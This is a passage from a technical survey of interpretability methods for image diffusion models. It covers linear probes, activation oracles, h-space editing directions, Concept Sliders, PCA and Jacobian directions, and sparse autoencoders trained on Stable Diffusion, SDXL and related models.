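| Activations from the same network with random weights | The property is easy to extract without any learned representation |
| The half-finished image | The property is already visible, so the activations may add nothing |
| The prompt alone | The answer follows from the prompt |
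| Activations from a different image | The decoder is giving common answers |

### Depth and objects in Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents how near or far the parts of a scene are, although its training images came without depth data. They generated 1,000 images, each in 15 denoising steps, and kept 617 after removing offensive or distorted images and those without depth or a clear main object. They labeled the images with two existing networks, using TRACER to outline the most eye-catching object and MiDaS to estimate relative depth at every pixel. They then trained linear probes on 246 images to predict these labels from the activations of the self-attention layers, and tested the probes on the other 371.

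For objects, the score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and labelled regions, divided by the sum of their areas. On a single image, a Dice of 0.85 corresponds to an IoU of 0.74. For depth, the score is the root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

| Source of the activations | Object, step 5 | Object, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
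| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-Net | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Image autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| U-Net with random weights, best result | not reported | 0.30 | not reported | 0.95 |

The probes improved rapidly over the first five steps and hardly at all afterwards. In one example, the probe outlined the main object at the second step. TRACER could not find the objects in images decoded that early, and MiDaS failed on an image of a hotel room until step 11. This comparison may overstate how hidden the layout was, because Chen and colleagues decoded the noisy latents rather than the running estimate of the clean image, which might already have shown a blurred version of the room.

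They then tested whether changing the representation would change the picture. For each test image, they made five shifted versions of the object's outline, each moved 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. During the first five denoising steps, they adjusted the activations in the enlarging half of the U-Net until the probe predicted the shifted outline, with the same prompt and starting noise. The median Dice between the intended outline and the object in the new image was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited image. A similar edit to depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Editing the object's position late in generation had little effect.

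Editing the activations moved objects to the chosen places, which an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to do. This is good evidence that later layers respond to the information the probe found. It is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on that information, because ordinary prompts might never produce the edited activations.

### Asking questions in natural language

A probe trained to detect depth can't identify what a person is wearing, so each new concept needs a new probe. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training language models to answer questions about the activations of other language models. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) adapted the idea to image diffusion models in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, with their Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO).

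The model under study is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer with 24 blocks, which makes a 512×512 image in 28 denoising steps. The oracle works as follows:

1. During the pass that uses the prompt, record the image tokens after block 8, 14 or 20. There are 1,024 of them in a 32×32 grid, with 1,536 numbers each.
2. Shrink the grid to 8×8 with a small convolutional network, and convert each of the 64 results into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size that the language model Llama 3.1 8B uses.
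3. Put these vectors in place of 64 placeholder tokens before the question, scaled to the length of the placeholders' own vectors.
4. Let Llama generate the answer.

Yamamoto and colleagues trained the convolutional network together with LoRA adapters, small additions to Llama's weights, and left the original weights unchanged. They trained only the convolutional network for the first 1,000 updates, so that Llama wouldn't learn to ignore the placeholders while they still held noise. They trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21.

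The training data came from 500,000 prompts, each with one generated image and about five question-answer pairs, for a total of 2,499,010 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote the question-answer pairs. About a million are PromptQA pairs, about something the prompt specifies. For "A person repairs a bicycle beside an apartment stairwell", one such question is what the person is repairing. The other 1.5 million are ImplicitQA pairs, about details the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of the letter in an image made from "capital letter a".

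### How much the oracle reads

The test used 1,000 new prompts and 3,000 questions of each type. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the answers. Because it had also written the training data, Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the test at step 6 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, and the two agreed on more than 90% of the oracle's answers. These are Gemini's results:

| Source of the answer at step 6 | PromptQA (%) | ImplicitQA (%) |
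| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle without activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Oracle with another image's activations | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Vision-language model with the half-finished image | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Oracle with the correct activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

More than a third of the ImplicitQA answers are right without any activations. Yamamoto and colleagues tried to remove guessable questions, but they filtered PromptQA more strictly, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. The shuffled control is the most informative because the oracle still receives activations of the usual kind, but from the wrong image. Compared with this control, the correct activations add 33 points on PromptQA and 29 on ImplicitQA.

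The vision-language model, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, was given the running estimate of the clean picture, which makes for a better comparison than the noisy images in Chen and colleagues' study. The oracle outperformed it at all three steps, especially step 6, so the activations probably contain details that the blurred estimate doesn't show. But the oracle had been trained on 2.5 million questions of the same kind, while the vision-language model was a standard release, and this difference in training may explain some of the gap.

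The oracle might also have recovered the prompt from the activations and guessed its answers from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in similar decoders for language models. On six sets of factual questions, a decoder with access to Llama's activations averaged 64% correct, and so did Llama when given only the original text. In another test, decoders with knowledge that the target model lacked used that knowledge in their answers.

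Yamamoto and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the full prompt to a language model, and the prompt plus the half-finished image to the vision-language model. Both scored roughly 80–90% on PromptQA, but the oracle did better than either on ImplicitQA at every step, so knowing the prompt doesn't account for its success.

A language model that answers questions about the activations may still infer one part of the image from another. If the activations encode a sunny beach, the language model can answer "blue" when asked about the colour of the sea, even if the activations contain nothing about that colour yet. A correct answer then shows only that the activations contain enough to make "blue" likely, not that they represent blue. A stricter test would use images that break the usual association, such as a beach beside a red sea.

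A wrong answer from an oracle is also ambiguous, because the concept may be absent from the activations or the oracle may be unable to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this distinction. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list invented and vague answers among the weaknesses of existing oracles. Low scores from linear probes are ambiguous in a similar way. Zhan and colleagues say their lower scores for material could mean that Stable Diffusion models material poorly, or that a linear probe is too simple to find it.

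### Which properties become readable when

PromptQA accuracy stayed about the same at steps 6, 13 and 21, whereas ImplicitQA accuracy tended to rise. Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the ImplicitQA questions into 12 categories and compared the gains:

| Kind of property | Change in accuracy from step 6 to step 21 |
| --- | --- |
| Placement and presence of objects, lighting, viewpoint | Small |
| Number of objects | Large, mostly between steps 13 and 21 |
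| Material, colour | Large, mostly between steps 6 and 13 |
| Exact kind of object, clothing and hair | Large |

This order agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that layout appears early, and with tests that change the prompt partway through generation. However, the table shows when the oracle can answer questions about a property, which may be later than when the model determines it. Questions about presence are also easier to guess than questions about clothing, because they usually have yes-or-no answers. The three oracles were trained separately, and only once each, because a run takes about nine days on one graphics processor. Each performs worse at steps further from the one it was trained on.

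The oracle reads only image tokens. Yamamoto and colleagues cite Dahary and colleagues (2026), who used a language model to read the text tokens of diffusion transformers and found that, at early steps, these tokens also contain a lot of information about the final image.

### Steering through the oracle

Yamamoto and colleagues tested whether the oracle relied on accidental patterns in the activations by training LoRA adapters on Stable Diffusion to change the oracle's answers. If the oracle did rely on such patterns, this training shouldn't produce the intended images. For a pencil sketch, the training rewarded activations at step 6 for which the oracle scored "Pencil" above "Photography" as the medium. A second loss term kept the oracle's answers about the rest of the image close to the originals.

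They compared the results on eight attributes, with 32 prompts each, against the same procedure run through the vision-language model and against Concept Sliders, which trains adapters from pairs of opposing phrases. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the attribute was present. A strong enough edit can replace the whole scene, so each method used its most successful strength among those that kept the average DreamSim distance from the original images within a limit.

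| Method | DreamSim ≤ 0.3 | DreamSim ≤ 0.4 | DreamSim ≤ 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision-language model | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| DAO | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

At the middle limit, Concept Sliders did better on watercolour (1.00 against 0.91) and tied on rain and minimal composition. The large gap at the tightest limit may be partly due to the choice of strengths, as Yamamoto and colleagues tried six for the oracle and only four for Concept Sliders. They also selected the strengths on the same 32 prompts they used for the final scores. This kind of training can go wrong. For example, the vision-language model's adapter for "minimal composition" replaced the scene with a close-up of a glowing display.

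### Ranking components by the oracle's answers

The oracle can also help find which parts of the diffusion model affect an attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. They measured how strongly the oracle preferred one answer to the other at step 6:

M = log P("red door") − log P("blue door")

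A component's score estimates how much M would change if the component's output changed from its "blue" value to its "red" one. The score is the dot product of the difference between the component's outputs in the two runs and the average gradient of M with respect to that output, taken over 32 points between the runs. They ranked 1,375 components this way, mostly attention heads, which they split into contributions from text and image tokens.

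To check the ranking, they copied the outputs of the top components from one run into the other at all 28 steps. Across five attributes, copying four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases, and copying 32 changed it in 86%. With the vision-language model, the rates were 33% and 60%, and with random components they were 8% and 13%. The vision-language model came close to the oracle on door colour and the main subject, but not on artistic style. Because the copied outputs come from a normal run, this is better evidence than steering that the model uses these components.

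Some of the top components matter for almost every attribute. The feed-forward layer in the first block scored highly for all of them, and it became more important in later steps, while attention to text tokens became less important. To separate these general effects from specific ones, Yamamoto and colleagues trained steering adapters on only eight components at a time. Averaged over four changes, such as making a red door blue, adapters on the attribute's own top eight components succeeded in 34% of images, compared with 17% for another attribute's top eight and 8% for random components. For making a dry object wet, adapters on the attribute's own top eight succeeded in only 12% of images.

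## Finding directions that change a concept

A vector that makes one generated face smile may not work on another, or may also make it look older. A useful direction for smiling has to work on many images, have a stronger effect when scaled up, and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Some methods start from a concept that the user can name. Others search without a named concept, and people then interpret the directions found.

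### h-space and the asymmetric reverse process

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) looked for directions in h-space, their name for the activations at the middle of the U-Net. Their models took no prompts, and each generated one kind of image, such as faces, dogs or churches, at 256×256 pixels. The middle layer has an 8×8 grid with 512 numbers at each position, or 32,768 in total, compared with 196,608 in the image.

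Kwon and colleagues argue that ordinary denoising largely cancels a change to the predicted noise. A DDIM step without fresh noise computes

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P_t + D_t

P_t is the current estimate of the clean image, and D_t = √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t) adds back the noise that should remain at the next step. An edit that shifts the predicted noise by Δε changes the two terms in opposite directions. At t = 500 on Ho and colleagues' schedule, the P_t term changes by −0.9648 · Δε and the D_t term by 0.9595 · Δε, so their sum changes by only −0.0053 · Δε.

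Their remedy, the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp), runs the network twice at each step, with and without a shift Δh_t in h-space. Only the clean estimate uses the shifted run:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P_t(h_t + Δh_t) + D_t(h_t)

The cancellation argument covers only one step, but the small effects left after cancellation can add up over many steps. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, applied their edits to both terms and still changed the images as intended, with one network pass per step instead of two. They found that editing only one term makes edits stronger but isn't necessary.

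Kwon and colleagues need only two phrases, such as "face" and "smiling face", to learn a shift. One loss term encourages the change from the original clean estimate to the edited one to point the same way in CLIP's space as the change from the first phrase to the second. Another penalises any departure from the original image. A small network outputs the shift for each h_t and t. Training it on 1,000 images took about 20 minutes on three RTX 3090 graphics cards. For smiling, the sampler applies the shift from t = 1,000 down to t = 513, then denoises as usual, and from t = 167 adds fresh noise to sharpen the details. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on this three-stage process.

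With labelled images, one can skip the optimisation. Haas and colleagues scored generated faces with a classifier for 40 attributes, took the highest- and lowest-scoring images for each attribute, and averaged the differences in their h-space activations:

v = (1/n) · Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

The smile direction settled down after a few labelled examples. Computing it from the starting noise instead took more than 200.

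### Do the directions carry over?

Kwon and colleagues optimised an h-space shift to make one face smile, and adding it to other faces made them smile too. A shift optimised in the predicted noise distorted the other faces. Scaling the h-space shift changed the strength of the smile, and negative scaling, which they had not used in training, reversed it. Adding several shifts together combined their effects. They averaged the shifts over 20 images, and then over all the editing steps, and got almost the same results for attributes common in the training data. The averages worked less well for unusual targets such as Pixar characters, and the shifts moved further from the average as generation went on.

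This evidence consists mostly of example images, but Kwon and colleagues also asked 80 people to choose between images from Asyrp and from DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each edit. People preferred Asyrp overall in 94.9% of choices for smiling and sad faces, 63.1% for faces turned into Pixar characters or Neanderthals, and 76.8% for churches. The 94.9% figure is the least reliable because there were no official DiffusionCLIP models for smiling and sad faces, so Kwon and colleagues had to train their own.

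They also tried the same training at other layers. Training at the first six hardly changed the image, the layers just before and after the middle worked but were hard to tune, and later ones produced severe artefacts. Even in the middle, edits rarely affected the overall style or secondary objects. On a model trained on ImageNet's thousand object classes, "orange" had no single direction, because a whole orange, a sliced orange and a pile of oranges needed separate treatment.

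Haas and colleagues provide better evidence that the model normally uses h-space, because they copied activations from ordinary runs. They generated two face images and swapped their h-space activations at every step, keeping each image's starting noise fixed. The swap exchanged features such as gender but left each background in place, so the background must reach the output by another route, presumably the skip connections.

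Researchers disagree about whether these edits should follow a straight line. *RemEdit* (2026) argues that the stability of h-space comes more from the curved geometry of the diffusion process than from linearity. There is less evidence on text-to-image models. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that paintings by different artists form separate clusters in the h-space of a latent diffusion model, even after some noise is added, but this shows only that style can be detected there, not that it can be edited. The best place to intervene may also depend on the prompt. Prakash and colleagues' spectacles edit worked best in the enlarging half of the U-Net for Jack Sparrow, but succeeded in the shrinking half for Simba, the cartoon lion.

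### Concept Sliders

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, edit the model's weights instead of its activations. They keep each original weight matrix W_0 and add a small LoRA adapter:

W = W_0 + α · BA

B and A are narrow matrices, so their product can change the layer in only a few independent ways. For a layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs, a rank-4 adapter has 10,240 numbers, while the full matrix has 1,638,400. The user sets α when generating an image.

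An age slider could use the target prompt c = "person" and the opposing prompts c₊ = "old person" and c₋ = "young person". Training adjusts the adapter until the modified model's prediction for "person" matches

ε_θ(x_t, c) + η · [ ε_θ(x_t, c₊) − ε_θ(x_t, c₋) ]

The predictions in this formula come from the original model, and η sets the size of the shift. After training, a positive α makes people older and a negative α makes them younger, without retraining or extra prompts.

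The difference between "old person" and "young person" includes everything the model associates with age, which may include race. To remove the effect of race, Gandikota and colleagues add the same race to both prompts and sum the differences over several races. Race should then mostly cancel within each pair, but the user has to anticipate the side effect.

They trained sliders for 30 text concepts, mainly on SDXL, and compared four of the sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which changes the prompt while reusing cross-attention maps from the original image. A larger gain in CLIP score means a stronger match to the requested edit, and a lower LPIPS means less change to the image.

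| Edit | CLIP gain, Prompt-to-Prompt | CLIP gain, slider | LPIPS, Prompt-to-Prompt | LPIPS, slider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 1.10 | 3.93 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 | 5.59 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Rusty | 7.67 | 7.60 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The sliders did as well or better on the edit while changing less of the image. LPIPS is probably low partly because Gandikota and colleagues leave the slider off for the first steps, when the layout forms.

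Pairs of images can replace the prompts when a concept is hard to describe. The adapter learns to reproduce the "before" images at negative strength and the "after" images at positive strength. A slider for eye size enlarged the eyes to 2.75 times their original area, with an LPIPS of 0.06.

Concept Sliders are good evidence that a small change to the weights can control a concept, but weaker evidence about how the unmodified model represents that concept, because training may add a new mechanism that has the same effect.

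### Principal components

The simplest way to find directions for concepts nobody has named is to look at how activations vary. Haas and colleagues generated random faces, recorded the activations in h-space at every step, and ran a principal component analysis (PCA) for each step. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. To edit an image, they add the component of the same rank at every step.

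This method needs enough images, but no labels, text or training. Several leading components changed pose, gender, age or smile, while random directions of the same length had little effect and longer ones damaged the image. Most components had global effects, and the smile was the only local one Haas and colleagues noticed. Components were harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms, where the images are less uniform than aligned faces. A component may also combine several concepts or match none that people recognise.

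### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

PCA finds directions for a collection of images, but directions can also be found for a single image. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) look for the small change to the noisy image x_t that most changes its h-space activation, h. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to x_t, so a small change v in x_t changes h by about Jv. They therefore find the v of length 1 that makes Jv longest.

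The singular value decomposition of J gives input directions v_1, v_2, … (the right singular vectors) and output directions u_1, u_2, …, each set having length 1 and meeting at right angles. They satisfy J·v_i = s_i·u_i, with singular values s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ 0. Any input of length 1 can be written as v = c_1·v_1 + c_2·v_2 + …, where the squares of the c_i add up to 1. Because the u_i are at right angles,

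‖Jv‖² = c_1²·s_1² + c_2²·s_2² + … ≤ s_1²

No choice of v can exceed the right-hand side, and v = v_1 reaches it, so the top right singular vector v_1 is the change that moves h-space most.

For a small example, let h_1 = 3x_1 and h_2 = 4x_1 + 5x_2. Then

J = [3 0; 4 5] and JᵀJ = [25 20; 20 25]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Changing x_1 alone by 1 moves h by (3, 4), and changing x_2 alone by 1 moves it by (0, 5). Both have length 5. The eigenvectors of JᵀJ are the right singular vectors of J, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values:

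| Input direction | Eigenvalue of JᵀJ | Distance h moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v_1 = (1, 1)/√2 | 45 | √45 ≈ 6.71 |
| v_2 = (1, −1)/√2 | 5 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |

Changing both inputs together moves h further than changing either one by the same total length, and changing them in opposite directions moves it much less.

The full Jacobian for the 256×256 face models would have about 6.4 billion entries. Park and colleagues avoid storing it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J and then Jᵀ, which turns the vector towards v_1. In the example, (1, 0) becomes (25, 20) after one round and (1025, 1000) after two, which is almost exactly the direction of v_1. Finding 50 directions for an image takes 3–4 minutes on one RTX 3090, and finding three takes 10 seconds.

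These directions need no labels, but a large singular value only means that h-space responds strongly, so people still have to look at the edited images to see what changed. Park and colleagues edited x_t at a single step and changed age, species, expression and texture. Random directions ruined the images, but produced meaningful changes, such as a new pose, once projected onto the span of the directions they had found. The evidence is again mostly visual. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the directions also depend on the prompt used to compute them. With the prompt "lion", all the top directions made the image more lion-like.

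To reuse a direction on a second image, Park and colleagues convert it to h-space, project it onto the second image's own leading directions, and convert it back. This worked well at the start of generation but poorly at 0.6T, by which point the two images' leading directions had diverged. Kwon and colleagues similarly found that their shifts became less consistent at later steps. In Stable Diffusion, however, edits at the start often caused drastic, unexpected changes, so the step where directions transfer best may be a bad one for editing.

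Haas and colleagues use a different Jacobian, the derivative of the predicted noise with respect to h. Its leading right singular vectors are the directions in h-space that change the predicted noise most. These directions produced local edits that PCA had missed, such as closing the eyes or raising the eyebrows, and often worked on faces other than the one used to find them. A mask can restrict the search to one part of the image.

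### Learning concepts from a set of images

*NoiseCLR* (2023) searches for directions by learning a set of vectors that take the place of a text prompt. Each vector changes the model's noise prediction for an image. Contrastive learning on unlabelled images makes the changes from one vector similar across images, and the changes from different vectors dissimilar. This favours directions with consistent and distinct effects, but the objective doesn't require these effects to be recognisable to a person.

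Liu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Compositional Concepts Discovery with Text-to-Image Generative Models*, split a collection of images into concepts that can be combined. They represent the prediction for image i as

ε_θ(x_t) + Σ_k w_ik · [ ε_θ(x_t, c_k) − ε_θ(x_t) ]

All images in the collection share the concept vectors c_k, and the weight w_ik specifies how much of concept k image i contains. Training finds both the vectors and the weights by minimising the usual noise-prediction error. The method separated art styles in paintings, objects and lighting in kitchen scenes, and classes in ImageNet photographs. The concepts could be recombined in new images and used for classification. They describe the chosen collection as the model represents it, so a different collection would give different concepts.

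### Many directions from one prompt

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, criticise both of these methods, saying that NoiseCLR's directions can be arbitrary and that Liu and colleagues' are often redundant or meaningless. Their own method needs only a prompt:

1. Generate about 5,000 images from the prompt with different starting noise, and keep the estimated clean image at each step.
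2. Convert the estimates to CLIP vectors and find their principal components v_i.
3. Train a LoRA adapter for each component, so that switching it on moves the image's CLIP vector in that direction. The loss for one adapter is 1 − cos(Δφ_i, v_i), where Δφ_i is the change in the CLIP vector.

Finding 64 directions in a four-step version of SDXL took less than two hours on one A100 graphics card. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can read images, named the sliders from pairs of images with and without each effect.

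To test variety, Gandikota and colleagues switched on three random sliders out of 32 for each image. People judged sets of these images more diverse than the base model's in 72.4% of comparisons and more useful in 66.0%. Both figures were 62.5% when the base model used more varied prompts written by a language model. The researchers also decomposed the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" into 64 directions. Images made with these directions were closer in FID to images made with the names of 4,388 artists than images from 64 hand-specified Concept Sliders were.

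SliderSpace measures variation in CLIP's space, so it can miss differences that CLIP represents poorly. People may also see directions at right angles in that space as related. If the sliders make images more varied than the prompt normally does, they go beyond the model's usual output for that prompt, perhaps by drawing on abilities that the prompt seldom triggers or by creating new effects through the added weights.

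### When an edit changes something else

An edit is entangled if it also changes concepts that the user wanted to keep. Park and colleagues found a direction that added a beard but also turned a woman into a man, which they attribute to the rarity of bearded women in the training data. One can measure such side effects by applying each edit to the same images and scoring every attribute, not only the intended one, before and after.

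Haas and colleagues did this with directions for smiling, glasses, age, gender and hats, using CLIP to score 100 images in each of ten repetitions. They then tried to remove the overlap between directions. For two directions the correction is

v_{1⊥2} = v_1 − (⟨v_1, v_2⟩ / ‖v_2‖²) · v_2

This subtracts the part of v_1 that lies along v_2. With v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.6, 0.8), the result is (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to v_2. The table shows the average change in CLIP's score for the intended attribute and for the other attribute that was most affected.

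| Edit | Intended, before | Largest side effect, before | Intended, after | Largest side effect, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smile | 0.26 | gender, 0.31 | 0.24 | glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | age, 0.68 | 0.38 | hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | gender, 0.66 | 0.59 | glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | age, 0.58 | 0.39 | smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | gender, 0.66 | 0.44 | smile, 0.13 |

Before the correction, three of the five edits changed another attribute's score more than the intended one. Afterwards none did, but some side effects remained. The age edit's effect on glasses fell only from 0.40 to 0.38, and the glasses edit's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Directions at right angles in h-space can still have overlapping effects in the image, because later layers process the activations nonlinearly. CLIP may also associate some attributes with each other, such as glasses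 with old age, so the measurement is worth repeating with a separate classifier or human raters.

A weaker edit usually has smaller side effects, so methods should be compared at the same change in the intended attribute. The correction reduced the age edit's effect on age by a fifth, but it reduced the edit's effect on gender from 0.66 to 0.16, far more than the weaker edit would explain.

### Diffusion transformers

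Slider methods also work on diffusion transformers. Gandikota and colleagues show SliderSpace directions for the prompt "toy" in FLUX.1-schnell, though their main measurements come from SDXL. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a small adapter on a FLUX image-editing model. The adapter's sign determines whether it turns the lights in a scene on or off. It learns only this one narrow control, from very little data. Yamamoto and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, described in the previous section, is broader evidence that Concept Sliders work on a diffusion transformer.

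The findings about h-space are harder to transfer to diffusion transformers because they have no narrow middle layer. The Jacobian calculation would work at any layer, but a researcher would have to choose one and check that distances between its activations correspond to meaningful differences between images. Park and colleagues relied on Kwon and colleagues' evidence that this correspondence holds in the U-Net, and left open whether it holds in transformers. Recent work often still uses the older U-Nets. *CASL* (2026), which uses sparse features as directions, runs its Asyrp baseline on a U-Net trained on celebrity faces.

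## Training a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions that can overlap, so it can find many more of them than principal component analysis can. It also needs no labels or named concepts. Researchers first developed the method for language models. The main example below is *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), which applies it to SDXL Turbo, a model that makes an image in one to four denoising steps.

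### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder, each consisting of one matrix and a bias. For an activation x it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

Each row of W_enc gives a score for one feature. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's vector, so the reconstruction x̂ is the learned bias b plus a weighted sum of at most k of these vectors. The dictionary size is the number of columns. Surkov and colleagues also add a second bias to the scores and set negative scores to zero.

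The encoder and decoder need separate matrices because the features overlap. Suppose x − b = (3, 1), and the dictionary has the vectors (1, 0) for "dog" and (0.6, 0.8) for "grass". The dot products with these vectors are 3 and 2.6, but using them as weights gives (4.56, 2.08) instead of (3, 1), because the overlap is counted twice. The correct weights are 2.25 and 1.25. An encoder with the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) produces these weights, and it gives "dog" a score of zero when only grass is present.

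Training minimises the reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) · ‖x − x̂_aux‖²

The auxiliary term deals with dead features, which TopK always sets to zero. The first term gives these features no gradient, so it can't improve them. Surkov and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has been zero for the last 10 million training examples. x̂_aux is a reconstruction made only from the 256 dead features with the highest scores.

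The limit of k active features is the only part of training that encourages the SAE to learn recognisable concepts. The hope is that a dictionary able to rebuild any activation from ten entries will include entries for things that recur in images, such as faces or wood grain. A larger k makes the reconstruction more accurate but leaves more features to interpret at each image position.

### From prompts to a trained dictionary

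For SDXL Turbo, the procedure was as follows:

1. Choose the layer. The U-Net has 11 blocks that contain cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues removed each block's contribution in turn, compared the images for five prompts, and kept the four blocks with the largest effects. These are down.2.1 in the shrinking half, mid.0 in the middle, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the enlarging half.
2. Record activations. They generated one-step images from 1.5 million captions and recorded what each block added to its input. With 16×16 positions per image, this gave 384 million vectors of 1,280 numbers for each block, or nearly a terabyte at two bytes per number.
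3. Train one SAE per block, using the same SAE for all image positions. The main dictionaries had 5,120 features, four times the length of an activation. After every update, they rescaled each feature's vector to length 1, which makes activation strengths comparable between features.
4. Check the reconstruction on new prompts, both in the activations and in the image.
5. Count the dead features. They found none. It is also worth counting features that are active too often to be specific. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that recognise images, calls a feature "almost dead" if it activates on fewer than one in 10 million inputs and "dense" if it activates on more than one in 100.

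The usual measure of reconstruction is

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. To measure the effect on the image, Surkov and colleagues replaced a block's real output with the SAE's reconstruction while generating images from 100 prompts. The table gives explained variance in per cent, and the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images for 5,120 features and k = 10.

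| Block | 640 features, k = 10 | 5,120 features, k = 5 | 5,120 features, k = 10 | 5,120 features, k = 20 | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| down.2.1 | 62.8 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 78.8 | 0.26 |
| mid.0 | 51.5 | 50.8 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 0.16 |
| up.0.0 | 52.5 | 57.2 | 64.2 | 70.6 | 0.16 |
| up.0.1 | 58.7 | 59.5 | 67.1 | 74.2 | 0.15 |

At k = 10, making the dictionary eight times larger adds 7 to 12 points of explained variance. Doubling k from 10 to 20 adds 5 to 8 points without any extra features to train. The block down.2.1 has the highest explained variance but also the largest errors in the image, because it affects the whole composition and a small error there can move or resize objects. Surkov and colleagues keep such errors out of their experiments by adding feature vectors to the original activations instead of replacing the activations with reconstructions.

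### From one step to many

The SAEs were trained only on one-step generation but also worked on longer runs. With k = 160, the setting used for the editing benchmark RIEBench, explained variance stayed high throughout four-step generation in SDXL Turbo and 20-step generation in ordinary SDXL. The active features quickly became stable from one step to the next.

This is useful because it removes the need to record activations at every step. However, SDXL Turbo is a distilled version of SDXL, so the result provides little evidence about transfer between unrelated models. One-step generation also starts from pure noise, so a feature that appears only at low noise levels could be missing from the dictionary without lowering the explained variance much.

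SDXL uses classifier-free guidance and SDXL Turbo doesn't, so features have to be applied differently in SDXL. When Surkov and colleagues added a "tiger texture" feature to both the pass with the prompt and the pass without it, no tiger texture appeared. They got the best results by adding the feature in the pass with the prompt and subtracting it in the other. The guidance formula doesn't amplify a shift that both predictions share, but shifting the prediction with the prompt by δ and the other by −δ changes the guided prediction by (1 + 2w) · δ, where w is the guidance weight.

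### Block updates or full activations

Surkov and colleagues wanted to know what each block contributes, so they trained on block updates, the difference between a block's output and its input. The full activation also includes everything earlier layers added, so a feature found there may have originated much earlier. But later layers receive the full activation, and an SAE trained on updates will miss any concept that the block passes on unchanged. Full activations are therefore better for finding out what information is available at some point in the network, while updates are better for finding out where it came from. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, is suited to tracing how one feature leads to another.

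### Image model or text encoder

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, put the SAE on the text encoder instead. Many image models share the same few text encoders, so one SAE can serve several of them, and users can choose a concept by describing it in words. For removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they trained on layer 10 of the encoder's 12 layers, with k = 32 and 3,072 features. To edit a prompt with token vectors x, they encode a phrase that describes the concept, giving z_C, and compute

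x_steered = x + W_dec(λ · z_C)

where a negative λ removes the concept. On I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the rate of nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%. Over four sets of adversarial prompts, it fell from an average of 87.05% to 4.28%. Ordinary images suffered a little, with FID rising from 16.71 to 18.67. The I2P figure may be too favourable because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained this SAE on the I2P prompts themselves.

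These results also provide little information about individual features, because the edit uses all the features active for the phrase. Their decoded sum is roughly the phrase's token vectors minus the bias. Subtracting those vectors directly, without an SAE, might work nearly as well.

An SAE on the text encoder can't find details that the prompt doesn't specify, such as the colour of the door when the prompt is just "a door".

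### Handling the denoising steps

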